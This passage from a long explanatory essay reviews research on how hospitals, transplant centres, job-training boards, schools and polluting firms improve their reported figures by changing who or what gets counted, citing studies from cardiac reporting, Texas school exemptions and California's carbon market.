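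Yet overall survival after a heart attack was the same in both groups of states. Perhaps the missing procedures would have done little good, in which case doctors in the reporting states were right to avoid them. Or perhaps avoiding them did harm patients, but the effect on overall survival was too small to detect because the gap in treatment was only five patients in every 100. The states may also have differed in other ways that affect survival, which a comparison at a single time can't rule out.

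*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) found that hospitals in states with public reporting were less likely to treat cardiogenic shock with devices that pump blood for a failing heart. More of their shock patients died in hospital, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant among patients whose shock followed a heart attack.

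Doctors may be able to improve their published death rates for angioplasty more by choosing their patients than by treating them better. In the 1990s, most patients who died after the procedure had suffered a complication of it, so the death rate was a reasonable guide to technique. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024) cites more recent reviews of individual deaths, which found that the procedure rarely caused the death and that most of these patients died because they were already so ill. Even flawless technique could prevent few of those deaths, but a doctor could keep many of them off their own record by declining to treat the patients. Some states have since removed heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock from the published figures, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors there then became less reluctant to treat risky cases.

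It is still unclear whether publishing outcomes improves care overall. Reviews mostly find a benefit, according to *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019), but the results vary widely between studies. Most of the evidence comes from North American patients who had a heart procedure. Pooling such studies doesn't remove the weakness that Dranove and colleagues found in the New York research, which affects any study restricted to treated patients.

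Some studies of hospital reporting have found no effect on deaths. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016) reports that deaths in Cleveland, where hospitals took part in a public reporting scheme, fell no faster than in the rest of the state. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* compared 135 Japanese hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 similar hospitals that did not. It covered about 30,000 patients admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had a procedure, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how unadjusted death rates changed.

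### Kidney transplant centres

Poor results can threaten an American transplant centre's funding as well as its reputation. Since 2007 Medicare has compared the number of a centre's patients who die within a year of a kidney transplant with the number a statistical model predicts. Under the original rule, Medicare flagged a centre if actual deaths exceeded predicted deaths by more than 50% and the excess was unlikely to be due to chance. A centre flagged twice within 30 months could lose its Medicare funding. Few could survive that, because Medicare is the main insurer for these operations. Patients who die while waiting for a kidney do not count against the centre.

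When a donated kidney becomes available, the national allocation system contacts several transplant centres at once and gives each an hour to accept or decline it on a patient's behalf. A centre can decline almost unnoticed, because no rule requires it to tell the patient about the offer.

Ng's *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (2024) examined these offers from 2003 to 2012. Because Medicare publishes its model, Ng could estimate each centre's standing at the time of each offer. He compared centres near the 50% limit with centres far below it, before and after the rule. For a centre at the limit, the rule cut the probability of accepting a kidney by 22%. The fall was larger for medium- and high-risk combinations of patient and kidney than for low-risk ones. It was also larger at centres that performed few transplants.

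Centres still avoided risky cases even though the model adjusts for an extensive list of patient and donor characteristics. Ng attributes this to risky cases also being less predictable. Even if the model is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can push a centre over the limit, while a few lucky survivals bring no comparable reward. Luck affects small centres more. One extra death raises the ratio of actual to predicted deaths by 0.5 at a centre with two predicted deaths, but by only 0.05 at a centre with 20.

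Dranove and colleagues made the same argument about surgeons and added a motive for avoiding sick patients that doesn't depend on luck. They suggest that skill matters less when patients are healthy, so a poor surgeon with a healthy caseload gets results almost as good as an excellent surgeon's, but the gap would be wider if both treated sick patients.

Ng also followed everyone who received a kidney offer, including those whose centre declined it, and found little change in how many died within a year. He concludes that the rule mainly redistributed transplants. A kidney that one centre declines can go to a patient at another, and the first patient can usually stay on dialysis.

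Patients whose centres decline organs may still be worse off than patients elsewhere. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* (2022) describes a study of 9,628 people waiting for a heart. Each 10% increase in a centre's rate of accepting hearts for its highest-priority patients was associated with 27% fewer deaths on the waiting list, and patients who received a transplant did no worse over five years. This is a correlation, and better centres may both accept more hearts and take better care of waiting patients. The finding is consistent with Ng's result, because a centre that declines an organ can harm its own patients while helping another centre's. No patient benefits if every centre declines the organ, and *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* reports that the share of donated kidneys that went unused was rising.

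Transplant centres can also remove people from the waiting list. In *Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates*, Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2016) studied 315,796 kidney candidates between 2007 and 2014. Centres that had received at least one poor rating removed patients as "too sick" or for "other" reasons at a rate of 68.0 per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 44.6 at other centres. Centres with more poor ratings had higher removal rates.

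People removed by the poorly rated centres were about 10% less likely to die afterwards than people removed elsewhere. This suggests that these centres were removing healthier patients, rather than simply having sicker patients to begin with. After a poor rating, removals also rose at the same centres, while transplants fell. Schold and colleagues presented these results in a short conference abstract and claim only an association, but the change over time makes it harder to attribute the results to some permanent fault of the centres.

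Measuring an earlier stage of care may only lead providers to select easier patients earlier. Some report cards also score how quickly patients on a centre's waiting list receive a transplant. Kayler and Schold (2015), in *Failure to Account for Critical Candidate Characteristics*, found that centres with more minority, obese, diabetic or non-privately insured patients were more likely to score badly on this measure. They warn that centres may respond by keeping such patients off the list.

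### Job training in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up the main federal training programme for poor and unemployed Americans. Local boards, which included many business people, decided whom to train. States set targets for the boards, including the cost per trainee and the share of trainees who found jobs. Boards that beat their targets received extra money, and boards that missed them could lose control of the programme. The programme had money for only a small fraction of eligible people, so the boards would have had to turn most away even without targets.

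The law told the boards to serve people who could benefit from training and were most in need of it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) points out that these may not be the same people. Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole praised the programme because 68% of those who finished training found jobs. Critics replied that the boards had picked people who were easy to employ. Her figure also left out anyone who quit before finishing.

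Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1992), in *Reality or Illusion*, compared 9,109 people who entered the job training programme in Tennessee in 1987 with a sample of eligible people. People who had not completed high school made up 73% of the eligible population but 36% of trainees. City residents made up 62% of the eligible population and 24% of trainees, and people on disability benefits made up 12% and 4%. All three groups were less likely than others to find a job after training.

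However, the boards did not simply maximize their placement rates. They accepted mothers on welfare at least in proportion to their numbers, even though these mothers were among the hardest people to place. The researchers also found no sign that boards had picked people for qualities missing from the records, such as motivation, but their test was not strong because they had no characteristic that affected selection without also affecting job prospects.

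Tennessee's boards placed 71% of their trainees in jobs. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, estimate that the rate would have been about 62% if the boards had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible. The choice of trainees therefore accounted for about nine of the 71 percentage points, or an eighth of the placement rate. The study's earlier working paper put this share higher, at 18%.

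Even nine points may overstate what the boards did deliberately. The working paper attributes most of the fall to two groups, city residents and people without a high school diploma. A rural board can't enrol people from a city outside its area, so the shortage of city trainees partly reflects how places were spread across the state. Some people without a diploma may also never have applied, and the data don't separate them from people a board rejected.

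The Labor Department reported in 1985 that the new job-training programme served substantially the same groups as the one it replaced, which cast doubt on whether the targets had changed anything (Tugend, 1985, *New Job-Training Report Says 'Creaming' Charges Not Valid*). But the programme could still have chosen the most employable people within each group.

### Did choosing easier trainees waste the training?

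Heckman and colleagues asked whether this kind of selection reduced the good that training did. A placement target rewards a board for how trainees do after the programme, but the benefit of training is the difference between that and how they would have done without it. Suppose training raises one applicant's chance of a job from 60% to 65% and another's from 20% to 40%. The first applicant is more likely to find a job after training, but the second gains four times as much from it. If training raised the first applicant's chance from 60% to 90%, choosing that applicant would both improve the placement figures and do more good.

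Using data from an experiment within the programme, Heckman and colleagues found that selecting easier applicants had only small effects, good or bad, on the total benefit. The main objection to this selection is therefore that it was unfair, since the people most in need had less chance of a place. The same data showed that the targets were also flawed because trainees' results soon after the programme were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to their long-term gains. For example, a trainee who goes on to college earns little at first and more later, so can be counted as a failure despite having benefited from the programme.

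Heckman and colleagues also found that training centres responded to the targets, though the incentive was fairly mild. The reward went into the budget for the next year's trainees, and staff could not take it as a bonus.

Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, used stronger incentives, paying contractors largely according to how many long-term unemployed people they placed in lasting jobs. Critics accused contractors of "creaming and parking", or concentrating on the clients most likely to find work and giving the others little help. Job centres decided who joined, so contractors could not improve their results by turning people away. The government also paid more for groups it considered harder to place, but contractors could still favour the people who were easier to place within each group.

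Parking, or neglecting a client, doesn't change the measured population, because the client stays on the contractor's list and counts as someone without a job. A contractor can still save money by parking a client if helping them would cost more than it expects to earn. A fixed list of clients prevents contractors from leaving the people they fail out of their results, but doesn't by itself give them a reason to help those people.

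## Do schools remove weak students when graded on test scores?

A public school usually has to teach the children who live near it, so it can't turn away hard cases as freely as a surgeon can. But it can often influence which pupils sit a test and whose scores count. This became important in the United States in the 1990s, when states began rating schools by their pupils' test scores. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required every state to do so. A school that kept missing its targets could lose pupils to other schools or be completely restructured.

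Most of the research concerns *special education*, the extra help that American schools must give pupils with disabilities. Early rating systems often left out these pupils' scores, partly to avoid penalising schools that taught many of them. Identifying a learning disability is more a matter of judgement than identifying a disability such as deafness. Cohen (2007), in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, cites a Colorado study in which only 43% of the pupils classified as learning disabled met the state's criteria. A school could therefore raise its rating by classifying a struggling pupil as disabled, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the classification wrong.

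### Disability classifications in Florida

Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Scores from pupils in most disability categories did not count. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, tested whether schools then moved more pupils into those categories. They compared each pupil across years, using about 4.3 million records, one per pupil per year, from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991 and 1999.

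In their simplest model, the test raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points, when the average over the whole period was 8.9%. But the share of pupils in these categories had already risen from 7.3% to 8.8% in the years before the test, and this model makes no allowance for that trend. Three further models separate low-income pupils (those eligible for free school lunches) from the rest, and two of them also allow for trends:

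| Allowance for trends over time | Better-off pupils | Low-income pupils |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.6 points | +7.4 points |
| One trend for all pupils | +1.0 points | +4.9 points |
| A separate trend for each group | +0.9 points | +4.8 points |

Most of the effect on better-off pupils disappears when the model includes a trend, but the gap between the two groups stays at almost four points. In the two counties where the researchers also had earlier test scores, the gap is only 1.6 points when the model includes separate trends.

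Even the estimates that account for trends look large compared with the raw figures. The average share of low-income pupils in exempt categories rose by 2.4 percentage points, from 9.6% in the five years before the test to 12.0% in the three years after it. The models follow individual pupils as they grow older, so their estimates aren't exactly comparable with these yearly shares. Still, the evidence that schools reclassified low-income pupils is stronger than the evidence on how many they reclassified.

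The timing of the reclassifications is stronger evidence that schools were responding to the test. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score affected the school. Among low-income third-graders not yet classified as disabled, 3.3% entered an exempt category the following year before the test existed, and 3.8% did so afterwards. The rate for better-off pupils stayed at 1.9%, and Figlio and Getzler found no significant change at the other three grade transitions between first and fifth grade. A general shift in attitudes to disability would probably have affected other grades too. But the increase is small, about one extra child for every 200 low-income pupils moving into fourth grade.

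Schools were also more likely to reclassify pupils who had done badly in mathematics the year before. The practice was more common in schools with many low-income pupils, which had more reason to fear a low rating. Some weak pupils who already had a recorded disability moved from a category that counted toward the school's rating to one that didn't.

Comparisons between whole states have not found the same pattern. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) cites a study by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond that found no link between strong accountability policies and special education rates after allowing for trends in each state. This is a reason to doubt that reclassification was widespread, but it is weaker evidence against small effects, because an increase of half a percentage point among poor children in one grade would barely change a state's average.

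### Suspensions at test time

A school can also keep a pupil away on test day by suspending them. David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which the school suspended two pupils. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that low-performing pupils tended to receive the harsher punishment throughout the year, but that the gap grew substantially during the testing period. Because both pupils took part in the same incident, differences in the offence are less likely to explain the gap than they would be if the suspensions were unrelated.

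According to Cullen and Reback, the behaviour was stronger in the grades that took the test. If teachers had just been more short-tempered at that time of year, pupils in the other grades should have been affected equally.

A spokeswoman for Florida's education department told Education Week that keeping weak pupils away would no longer help schools, because a 2002 change had tied rewards to improvement instead of overall performance. That removes the incentive to keep pupils away just because their scores are low, but a school could still gain by keeping away the pupils it expected to improve least, if their results were then excluded.

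### Vouchers and the cost of reclassifying a pupil

From 1999, Florida graded schools from A to F. If a school received two Fs within four years, its pupils could use vouchers to leave, and the school would lose the state funding attached to them. *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (Chakrabarti 2011) compared schools that narrowly received an F with schools that narrowly received a D. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but only the F schools would face vouchers if they received one more F.

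The school grades excluded most special education pupils and pupils with less than two years in a programme for English learners. In the first year of the scheme, the F schools put an extra 0.31% of their total enrolment into this excluded English-learner category in fourth grade and an extra 0.36% in third grade. In a school with 600 pupils, that is about two children in each grade. Third-graders did not yet take the test, but a child classified then would still be excluded the following year. There was no increase in second grade, or in the category for longer-term English learners, whose scores counted.

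Chakrabarti found no matching increase in special education in any of the three years she studied, even for learning disabilities and emotional problems, where schools have the most discretion. Her main explanation is a second voucher programme, the McKay Scholarship, which let any disabled pupil in a Florida public school move to a private school or another public one. By classifying a pupil as disabled, a school would remove a low score from its grade but risk losing the pupil and the funding attached to them.

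This explanation is plausible, but Chakrabarti did not test it directly. Parents and specialists also had to approve a disability classification, and the school then had to provide costly services. There was no increase in the first year either, before the McKay programme was fully running in 2000–01, though schools may have anticipated the vouchers. Her method measures only what the F schools did beyond what the D schools did, so it would show no effect if both groups had moved the same number of pupils into special education. Her result is therefore compatible with Figlio and Getzler's finding that the introduction of testing increased classification in general.

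### How Texas closed one loophole after another

Texas began rating schools in 1993, mainly by the share of pupils who passed state tests. The required pass rate soon applied separately to White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, so one weak group could hold down the whole school's rating. The purpose was to make schools attend to every group.

Cullen and Reback found that the rule also gave schools a reason to exempt pupils from the weakest groups. In years when Black pupils were behind others at the same school, their exemption rate was up to 14% higher than otherwise. For Hispanic pupils, it was up to 7% higher. Schools with a strong short-term reason to exempt more pupils were 11% more likely to increase exemptions from one year to the next, mostly through special education and absences. Cullen and Reback call this a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

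A clerical rule excluded some pupils from the count. Texas left out anyone who had joined the district after October, and until 1997 the spring test form had to match the autumn enrolment record exactly. Cullen and Reback give the example of a boy listed as Juan Garcia in the autumn and John Garcia in the spring, whom the state would have treated as a newcomer. These exemptions fell sharply after the state relaxed the matching rule.

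The treatment of special education was harder to fix. In the working paper *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi uses records of every pupil in Texas public schools to follow the state's attempts. At first the state left special education pupils out of the ratings, even if they took the main state test. In a survey Choi cites, 78% of the specialists who assess pupils for disabilities said poor test performance was the main reason for more than half of new referrals.

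In 1999 Texas began counting the scores of all special education pupils who took the test. About 14% of pupils were in special education, and most of them scored far below their classmates. But a committee of parents and school staff could still exempt a pupil from the test, and the number of exemptions rose steeply. Among eighth-graders in special education, the share who took the reading test fell from an average of 54% in 1996–98 to 44% in 1999–2002.

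The reform applied to the whole state at once, so Choi compared schools that already had many special education pupils, and so stood to lose more from the new rule, with schools that had few. For each additional ten percentage points in a school's special education share, the share of special education pupils taking the reading test fell by a further 7.3 points. Ten points is a large difference, since the average share was 13.8% and three-quarters of schools were below 16.5%.

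Schools exempted the weakest pupils first. By Choi's rough calculation, special education pupils in the bottom quarter for past scores became 36% less likely to take the test at an average school, compared with 2% for those in the top quarter. This pattern alone does not prove a motive, because schools trying to spare disabled children from an unsuitable test would also have exempted the weakest first. But that concern would not explain why exemptions jumped in the year these pupils' scores began to count, or why they rose most in the schools with the most to lose.

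In 2001 Texas banned nearly all exemptions for special education pupils, but it also introduced an alternative test for them that didn't count toward school ratings. Giving a weak pupil this test had the same effect on a school's rating as an exemption, and the share of special education pupils taking the main test did not recover. Texas began counting the alternative test in the ratings in 2004, but the same committees of parents and staff set its pass marks, which were low.

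| From | Rule for special education pupils | How a school could still protect its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Scores do not count | Place weak pupils in special education |
| 1999 | Scores on the main test count | Exempt weak pupils from the test |
| 2001 | Almost no exemptions allowed | Give weak pupils an alternative test that does not count |
| 2004 | The alternative test counts too | Set a low pass mark |

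Each reform removed one way of protecting the rating, but school staff still had a say in another decision with much the same effect. The last step changed what a pupil had to do to pass rather than who was measured, because every pupil was now counted.

After the 1999 reform, the average reading and mathematics scores of special education pupils rose because the weakest pupils stopped taking the test. The averages rose by about 0.1 standard deviations for every ten percentage points of special education share, but when Choi compared each pupil with his or her own earlier scores, the gain was indistinguishable from zero in both subjects.

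To prevent this nationwide, No Child Left Behind required schools to test disabled pupils and to meet a target for them as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler predicted in 2002 that schools would then have a reason to add stronger pupils to the group, such as high achievers with mild dyslexia. The law also let states ignore groups that were too small for reliable statistics. In 2009–10, only 35% of American public schools were accountable for disabled pupils as a group, according to figures cited in Tuchman's *Falling Below the Line* (2015).

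In Arkansas, a school's special education group counted only if it had at least 40 pupils. Tuchman found that the share of a school's pupils in special education was 1.5 percentage points lower when the school was below this threshold than when it was above. This is consistent with schools avoiding new classifications to stay under 40. But a school whose special education numbers fall for any reason is more likely to drop below the threshold, so some association would appear even without manipulation.

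### The missing tenth-graders of El Paso

Choi found that test exemptions in Texas tracked the school district's special education share more closely than the school's. This suggests that some of the pressure came from district leaders, who also received a rating. In El Paso, Texas, a district superintendent went to prison for a scheme to keep weak students from being tested.

Federal targets for Texas high schools depended on a test taken in tenth grade, so pupils who were never officially in tenth grade did not count toward them. A federal audit, reported by Zubrzycki (2013), found that the El Paso district placed all pupils arriving from abroad in ninth grade, whatever credits they had earned. At least two schools promoted pupils straight from ninth grade to eleventh. The district also encouraged some pupils to drop out. The higher ratings brought substantial bonuses.

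Other accounts describe direct pressure on families. Fox News' *Texas school superintendent gets 42 months for test scandal* reports that the scheme included threats to fine pupils for living outside the district. The Texas Tribune's *Officials Trade Blame, El Paso Schools Look Ahead* (2012) reports allegations that administrators sent truant officers to tell pupils to stay at home on test days, and that staff added or deleted credits to make pupils appear to be in another grade. Changing credits falsifies a transcript, but when pupils are told to stay at home, the scores that are recorded are still accurate.

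Ordinary enrolment figures showed that pupils were missing. Bowie High School had 381 ninth-graders in 2007 and 170 tenth-graders the following autumn, a fall of 55%, according to EdSurge's *El Paso's Desperate Anti-Cheating Moves*. Some pupils would have moved away or repeated the year anyway, but hardly more than half. Michels's *Sins of Omission* describes how Dan Wever, a retired school board member who liked to look through the district's data, noticed that tenth-grade classes had become remarkably small. In 2009 a school counsellor found 77 suspicious transcripts.

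Even so, state regulators at first cleared the superintendent, Lorenzo Garcia. He later pleaded guilty to two counts of fraud and was sentenced to 42 months. Michels reports in *Education Commissioner Removes El Paso ISD Board for Poor Response* that the state removed the local school board two years after clearing him. The case shows that people in charge of a district deliberately did what the statistical studies can only infer, but it is extreme, and a single prosecution can't establish how common such schemes are.

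In England, pushing pupils out in this way is called *off-rolling*. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, uses the term when a school takes a pupil off its register without a formal expulsion, or encourages the parents to withdraw the child, mainly for the school's own benefit. Official secondary school performance tables are based on the pupils registered in January of the final exam year, so a pupil who leaves the previous autumn does not lower the school's results. The register records when a pupil left but not whether anyone pressed the family to go, so the number of departures is only a starting point for estimating how much off-rolling takes place.

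### What happened to the pupils who no longer counted

Choi also followed pupils into adulthood. Among ninth-graders who had been in special education the year before, he compared those who reached tenth grade under the 1999 rule with those who reached it earlier. For every ten percentage points in the share of a high school's pupils in special education, the rule lowered the graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points and employment at ages 25 to 29 by 1.2 points. It also lowered annual earnings by about $309, though that estimate was only marginally significant. The rule had no significant effect on how many went to college.

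The losses fell almost entirely on pupils with low past scores, whom schools were also most likely to keep out of the exam. These pupils also became 2.5 percentage points less likely to reach tenth grade, when they would have taken the only exam that counted for their high school. Choi interprets this as dropping out, although official records show no rise in dropouts. Schools could also have kept pupils out of the exam by holding them back in ninth grade, as some did in El Paso.

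Choi's evidence that exclusion caused the harm is indirect. He observed that the groups that faced more exclusion did worse later, but schools may also have neglected those pupils in other ways. In addition, anyone who moved to another state appears as unemployed in the Texas records. This would exaggerate the fall in employment if former pupils of the schools under greater pressure were more likely to leave the state.

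In Chicago, low-achieving pupils seem to have benefited when schools moved them into special education, where their test scores didn't count. From 1996, the city put elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils, excluding those in special education, read at the national norm. The number of pupils in special education grew by nearly 10,000 in the three years after the policy began, compared with less than 1,000 in the three years before. Cohen found that low-achieving pupils who entered special education because of this pressure missed less school and were less likely to drop out of high school, though the effect on their grades was unclear.

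Cohen's estimate would be too favourable if schools under pressure had also given their weakest pupils other kinds of help. She argues that they did not, pointing out that low achievers' scores on the city's test fell at those schools. A more recent study of three states, *Special Education Substantially Improves Learning* (Coffey, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that special education itself is useful. Within three years, pupils scored 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than their earlier trends implied.

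To leave a pupil out of its test scores, a school in Chicago had to put the pupil in special education, which brought extra teaching and easier requirements for moving up a grade. The Texas pupils in Choi's study were already in special education, so an exemption brought them no new help and may have given the school less reason to care how much they learned. Leaving the measured population can therefore help or harm a pupil, depending on what else changes.

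This also makes it risky to stop reclassification with a uniform cap on special education. Texas later required districts to reduce special education to 8.5% of pupils. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) found that enrolment fell sharply and that the pupils affected completed less education. But special education costs an estimated 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary teaching (cited in Figlio and Getzler), so children placed there to raise a school's rating may take money and teachers' time from children who need them more.

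### Did accountability also improve teaching?

Excluding weak students can't account for most of the rise in Texas test scores in the 1990s. Between 1994 and 1998, the average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41% to 73% among Black pupils and from 52% to 81% among Hispanic pupils. Schools would have had to remove 44 of every 100 Black pupils to produce the first increase only by removing pupils who would fail. But the overall exemption rate fell after 1995, according to Cullen and Reback.

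Pupils may have learned less than the pass rates suggest. Choi cites research showing that Texas pupils improved much less on a national test that did not affect schools' ratings. Brian Jacob found that Chicago pupils also made smaller gains on a state exam with no consequences for schools than on the city's official test. Teaching to the test would explain this gap even if the same pupils took both exams.

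But some studies found benefits. According to Choi, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's 2011 study of No Child Left Behind found higher test scores. He also cites David Deming and colleagues (2016), who followed Texas pupils in general into adulthood and found a positive overall effect on their education and earnings. The benefit was concentrated in schools at risk of the lowest rating, and pressure to reach the higher ratings had no significant effect.

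Two studies cited by Chakrabarti found that pupils at Florida schools threatened with vouchers kept their gains in later years, and that the schools put more effort into instruction and teacher training. Lasting gains are less likely to come from practising for one particular test. Some of the schools that improved their teaching may also have moved a few pupils into the excluded language category, since the threat gave them reason to do both.

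The benefits that Deming and colleagues found are consistent with the harm in Choi's study. Only about one in seven Texas pupils was in special education, and the harm fell on the weakest of that group, so the average over all pupils could rise even as those pupils did worse.

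## When do measured emissions fall because the source has moved?

An emissions figure is usually a total, so it falls when any factory stops being counted, whether that factory is clean or dirty. By contrast, a surgeon who turns away an easy patient raises his death rate, because that rate is an average.

Every emissions total counts only the sources inside a boundary, such as the fence around one plant, the set of plants a firm owns, or the border of a state or country. Carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it enters the air, so moving a source outside the boundary lowers the total without helping the climate. Economists call this relocation *leakage*.

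Leakage can happen in three ways. A firm may shift production to another of its own plants, outside the boundary. It may lose customers to outside producers who can charge less because they don't have to pay for their emissions, even though nobody at the firm decided to move production. Or it may sell a plant, which takes the plant's emissions out of the firm's total but not the state's, because the plant hasn't moved.

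### The leakage rate

The *leakage rate* compares what happens on the two sides of the boundary:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ reduction in emissions inside.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cement works makes 125,000 tonnes of cement a year and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, or 100,000 tonnes in all. Its state then introduces a charge on emissions, and the works' emissions fall to 60,000 tonnes. The state's records show the same fall of 40,000 tonnes in each of these cases:

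| How the works' emissions fell | Change outside the state | Leakage rate | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cut emissions per tonne of cement to 0.48 | 0 | 0% | −40,000 |
| It lost 50,000 tonnes of sales, and rivals emitting 1.0 per tonne replaced half | +25,000 | 62.5% | −15,000 |
| It moved 50,000 tonnes of output to a plant emitting 0.6 per tonne | +30,000 | 75% | −10,000 |
| It moved 50,000 tonnes of output to a plant emitting 1.0 per tonne | +50,000 | 125% | +10,000 |

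Below 100%, the charge still reduces total emissions, though by less than the state's figures suggest. Above 100%, it increases them.

Both parts of the ratio are changes caused by the charge, so a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. If a firm would have opened a plant abroad anyway, that plant's emissions are not leakage.

### California's carbon market

In 2013 California introduced a cap-and-trade scheme to limit greenhouse gas emissions from power stations and large industrial plants. Each plant that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year had to cover its emissions with allowances. The state gave out some allowances free and auctioned others, and firms could trade them. No other state had a comparable scheme for industry, so a firm with plants in several states could avoid the cost by shifting production to its plants elsewhere.

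Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed firms from 2010 to 2015. They expected financially constrained firms to react most. In their account, a firm that can borrow cheaply runs every profitable plant, and California plants were still profitable after 2013. A firm that can't borrow cheaply has to choose among its plants, and the new cost could change its choice. They classified firms as constrained using six indicators, such as size and credit ratings, from 2003 to 2008, so long before the scheme began that it could hardly have affected the figures.

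The constrained firms reduced emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. Emissions at those other plants rose by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no operations in California. Allowing for trends within each industry reduced the two figures to 28% and 18%. Unconstrained firms' emissions did not change significantly in either place.

The 33% is the difference between two groups of plants, and emissions were growing in one of them. Part of the difference therefore comes from the increase outside California, and emissions in California fell by less than 33%.

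Constrained firms with plants both in California and in other states also increased their total emissions by about 21%. If the scheme caused the whole increase, their leakage rate was above 100%. This result is based on few firms, since only 70 in the sample had plants in both places, and about half of those were constrained. The increase is also harder to explain than the shift. The plants' emissions per dollar of sales did not change detectably, so a firm that merely moved production should have ended up with about the same total. Bartram and colleagues suggest that lower costs in other states could make it profitable for a firm to produce more there than it had produced in California.

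Several findings suggest that production moved. Output fell at the constrained firms' California plants and rose at their plants elsewhere. The increase was concentrated in plants that did the same kind of work as the California ones and appeared to have spare capacity, although the measure of spare capacity, employees per million dollars of sales, is crude. The increase was also larger in nearby states and in states with weaker environmental rules. Firms were probably not chasing faster growth elsewhere, since California's economy grew by 4.1% a year from 2013 to 2015, the fourth-highest rate of any state. No similar shift appeared when the analysis was repeated as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the scheme.

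The evidence that emissions fell in California is stronger than the evidence that they rose elsewhere. In California, the difference between constrained and unconstrained firms was significant at the 5% level with four of the six indicators of financial constraint. For plants in other states, it was significant with only three, at the looser 10% level, and the estimate roughly halved in the most demanding version of the model.

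### Selling the plant

Constrained firms also became more likely to sell their California plants. Every plant that firms in the sample gave up went to another owner rather than closing.

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020 to see whether the sales reduced pollution. They measured releases of toxic chemicals, not greenhouse gases. Where toxic chemicals are released matters, and a sale doesn't move the plant, so the people living nearby are exposed to whatever the new owner releases.

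The study followed the same plants over time, regardless of who owned them. Pollution and efforts to reduce it changed no differently at plants that changed owners than at plants that did not.

A seller might have kept the plants it could clean up and sold those it could not, or a buyer might have cut pollution at its other plants. Following only the plants that changed hands would miss either improvement. The researchers therefore added up pollution at all the sellers' and buyers' plants, and the total did not fall after the sales. If a sold plant releases as much as before, the seller's emissions fall by the same amount as the buyer's rise, so the leakage rate is 100% for a boundary drawn around the seller.

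Firms under more environmental pressure were more likely to sell polluting plants. An index of this pressure combined several signs, including coverage by agencies that rate firms on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and the political climate around a firm's headquarters. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a 54% increase in the likelihood of selling a polluting plant, compared with increases of between 9% and 31% for closing a plant or reducing its pollution. Buyers tended to face less scrutiny. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than sellers to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating.

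Sellers' ratings improved afterwards, but it is unclear by how much. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues put the gain in environmental ratings at 27% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. In their 2025 summary, they reported an average increase of 160%. The two figures may not conflict, because a percentage gain can be very large when the starting score is close to zero, but the draft's figure suggests a much smaller improvement.

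Sellers also became about five percentage points less likely to face enforcement action from the federal Environmental Protection Agency; the average likelihood was 7%. Some decline is expected, because a firm with fewer polluting plants has fewer places where inspectors can find a violation.

Duchin and colleagues interpret the sales as greenwashing, meaning that firms gave a false impression of becoming cleaner. Many buyers already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it, so the seller could go on using the plant's products. After a sale, sellers also talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors. Most of these patterns were absent when firms sold plants that did not pollute, so they are unlikely to be just ordinary consequences of selling a plant. This doesn't prove that any particular seller meant to mislead, but the pollution results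 don't depend on the seller's motive.

### Multinational companies

A country's climate policy may also push emissions abroad. In *Exporting pollution*, Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021) used data on how much carbon dioxide multinational firms emitted in each country where they operated. Firms based in countries with strict environmental policies did their polluting work in countries with weaker ones. Strict policy at home was the main cause, and lenient policy abroad played a smaller part.

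Yet Ben-David and colleagues also found that these firms emitted less carbon dioxide worldwide. If strict policies at home caused this, the policies moved some emissions abroad but reduced others, so the leakage rate was below 100%. But firms based in strict countries may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their emissions, such as what they make.

Studies of the European Union's Emissions Trading System, a cap-and-trade scheme that began in 2005, have found little sign of leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) analysed the emissions that 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the scheme, reported by region from 2007 to 2014. Multinationals should find it easier than most firms to move production, because they already have sites in several countries. Yet the study found no evidence that the scheme had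 moved emissions out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies or to countries with lax climate policies.

The data begin two years after the scheme did, so they can't show what companies emitted before it or whether any moved production at the start. They come from the Carbon Disclosure Project, to which companies report voluntarily. A company that would be embarrassed by where it had moved its emissions might choose not to report, and it would then be missing from the study.

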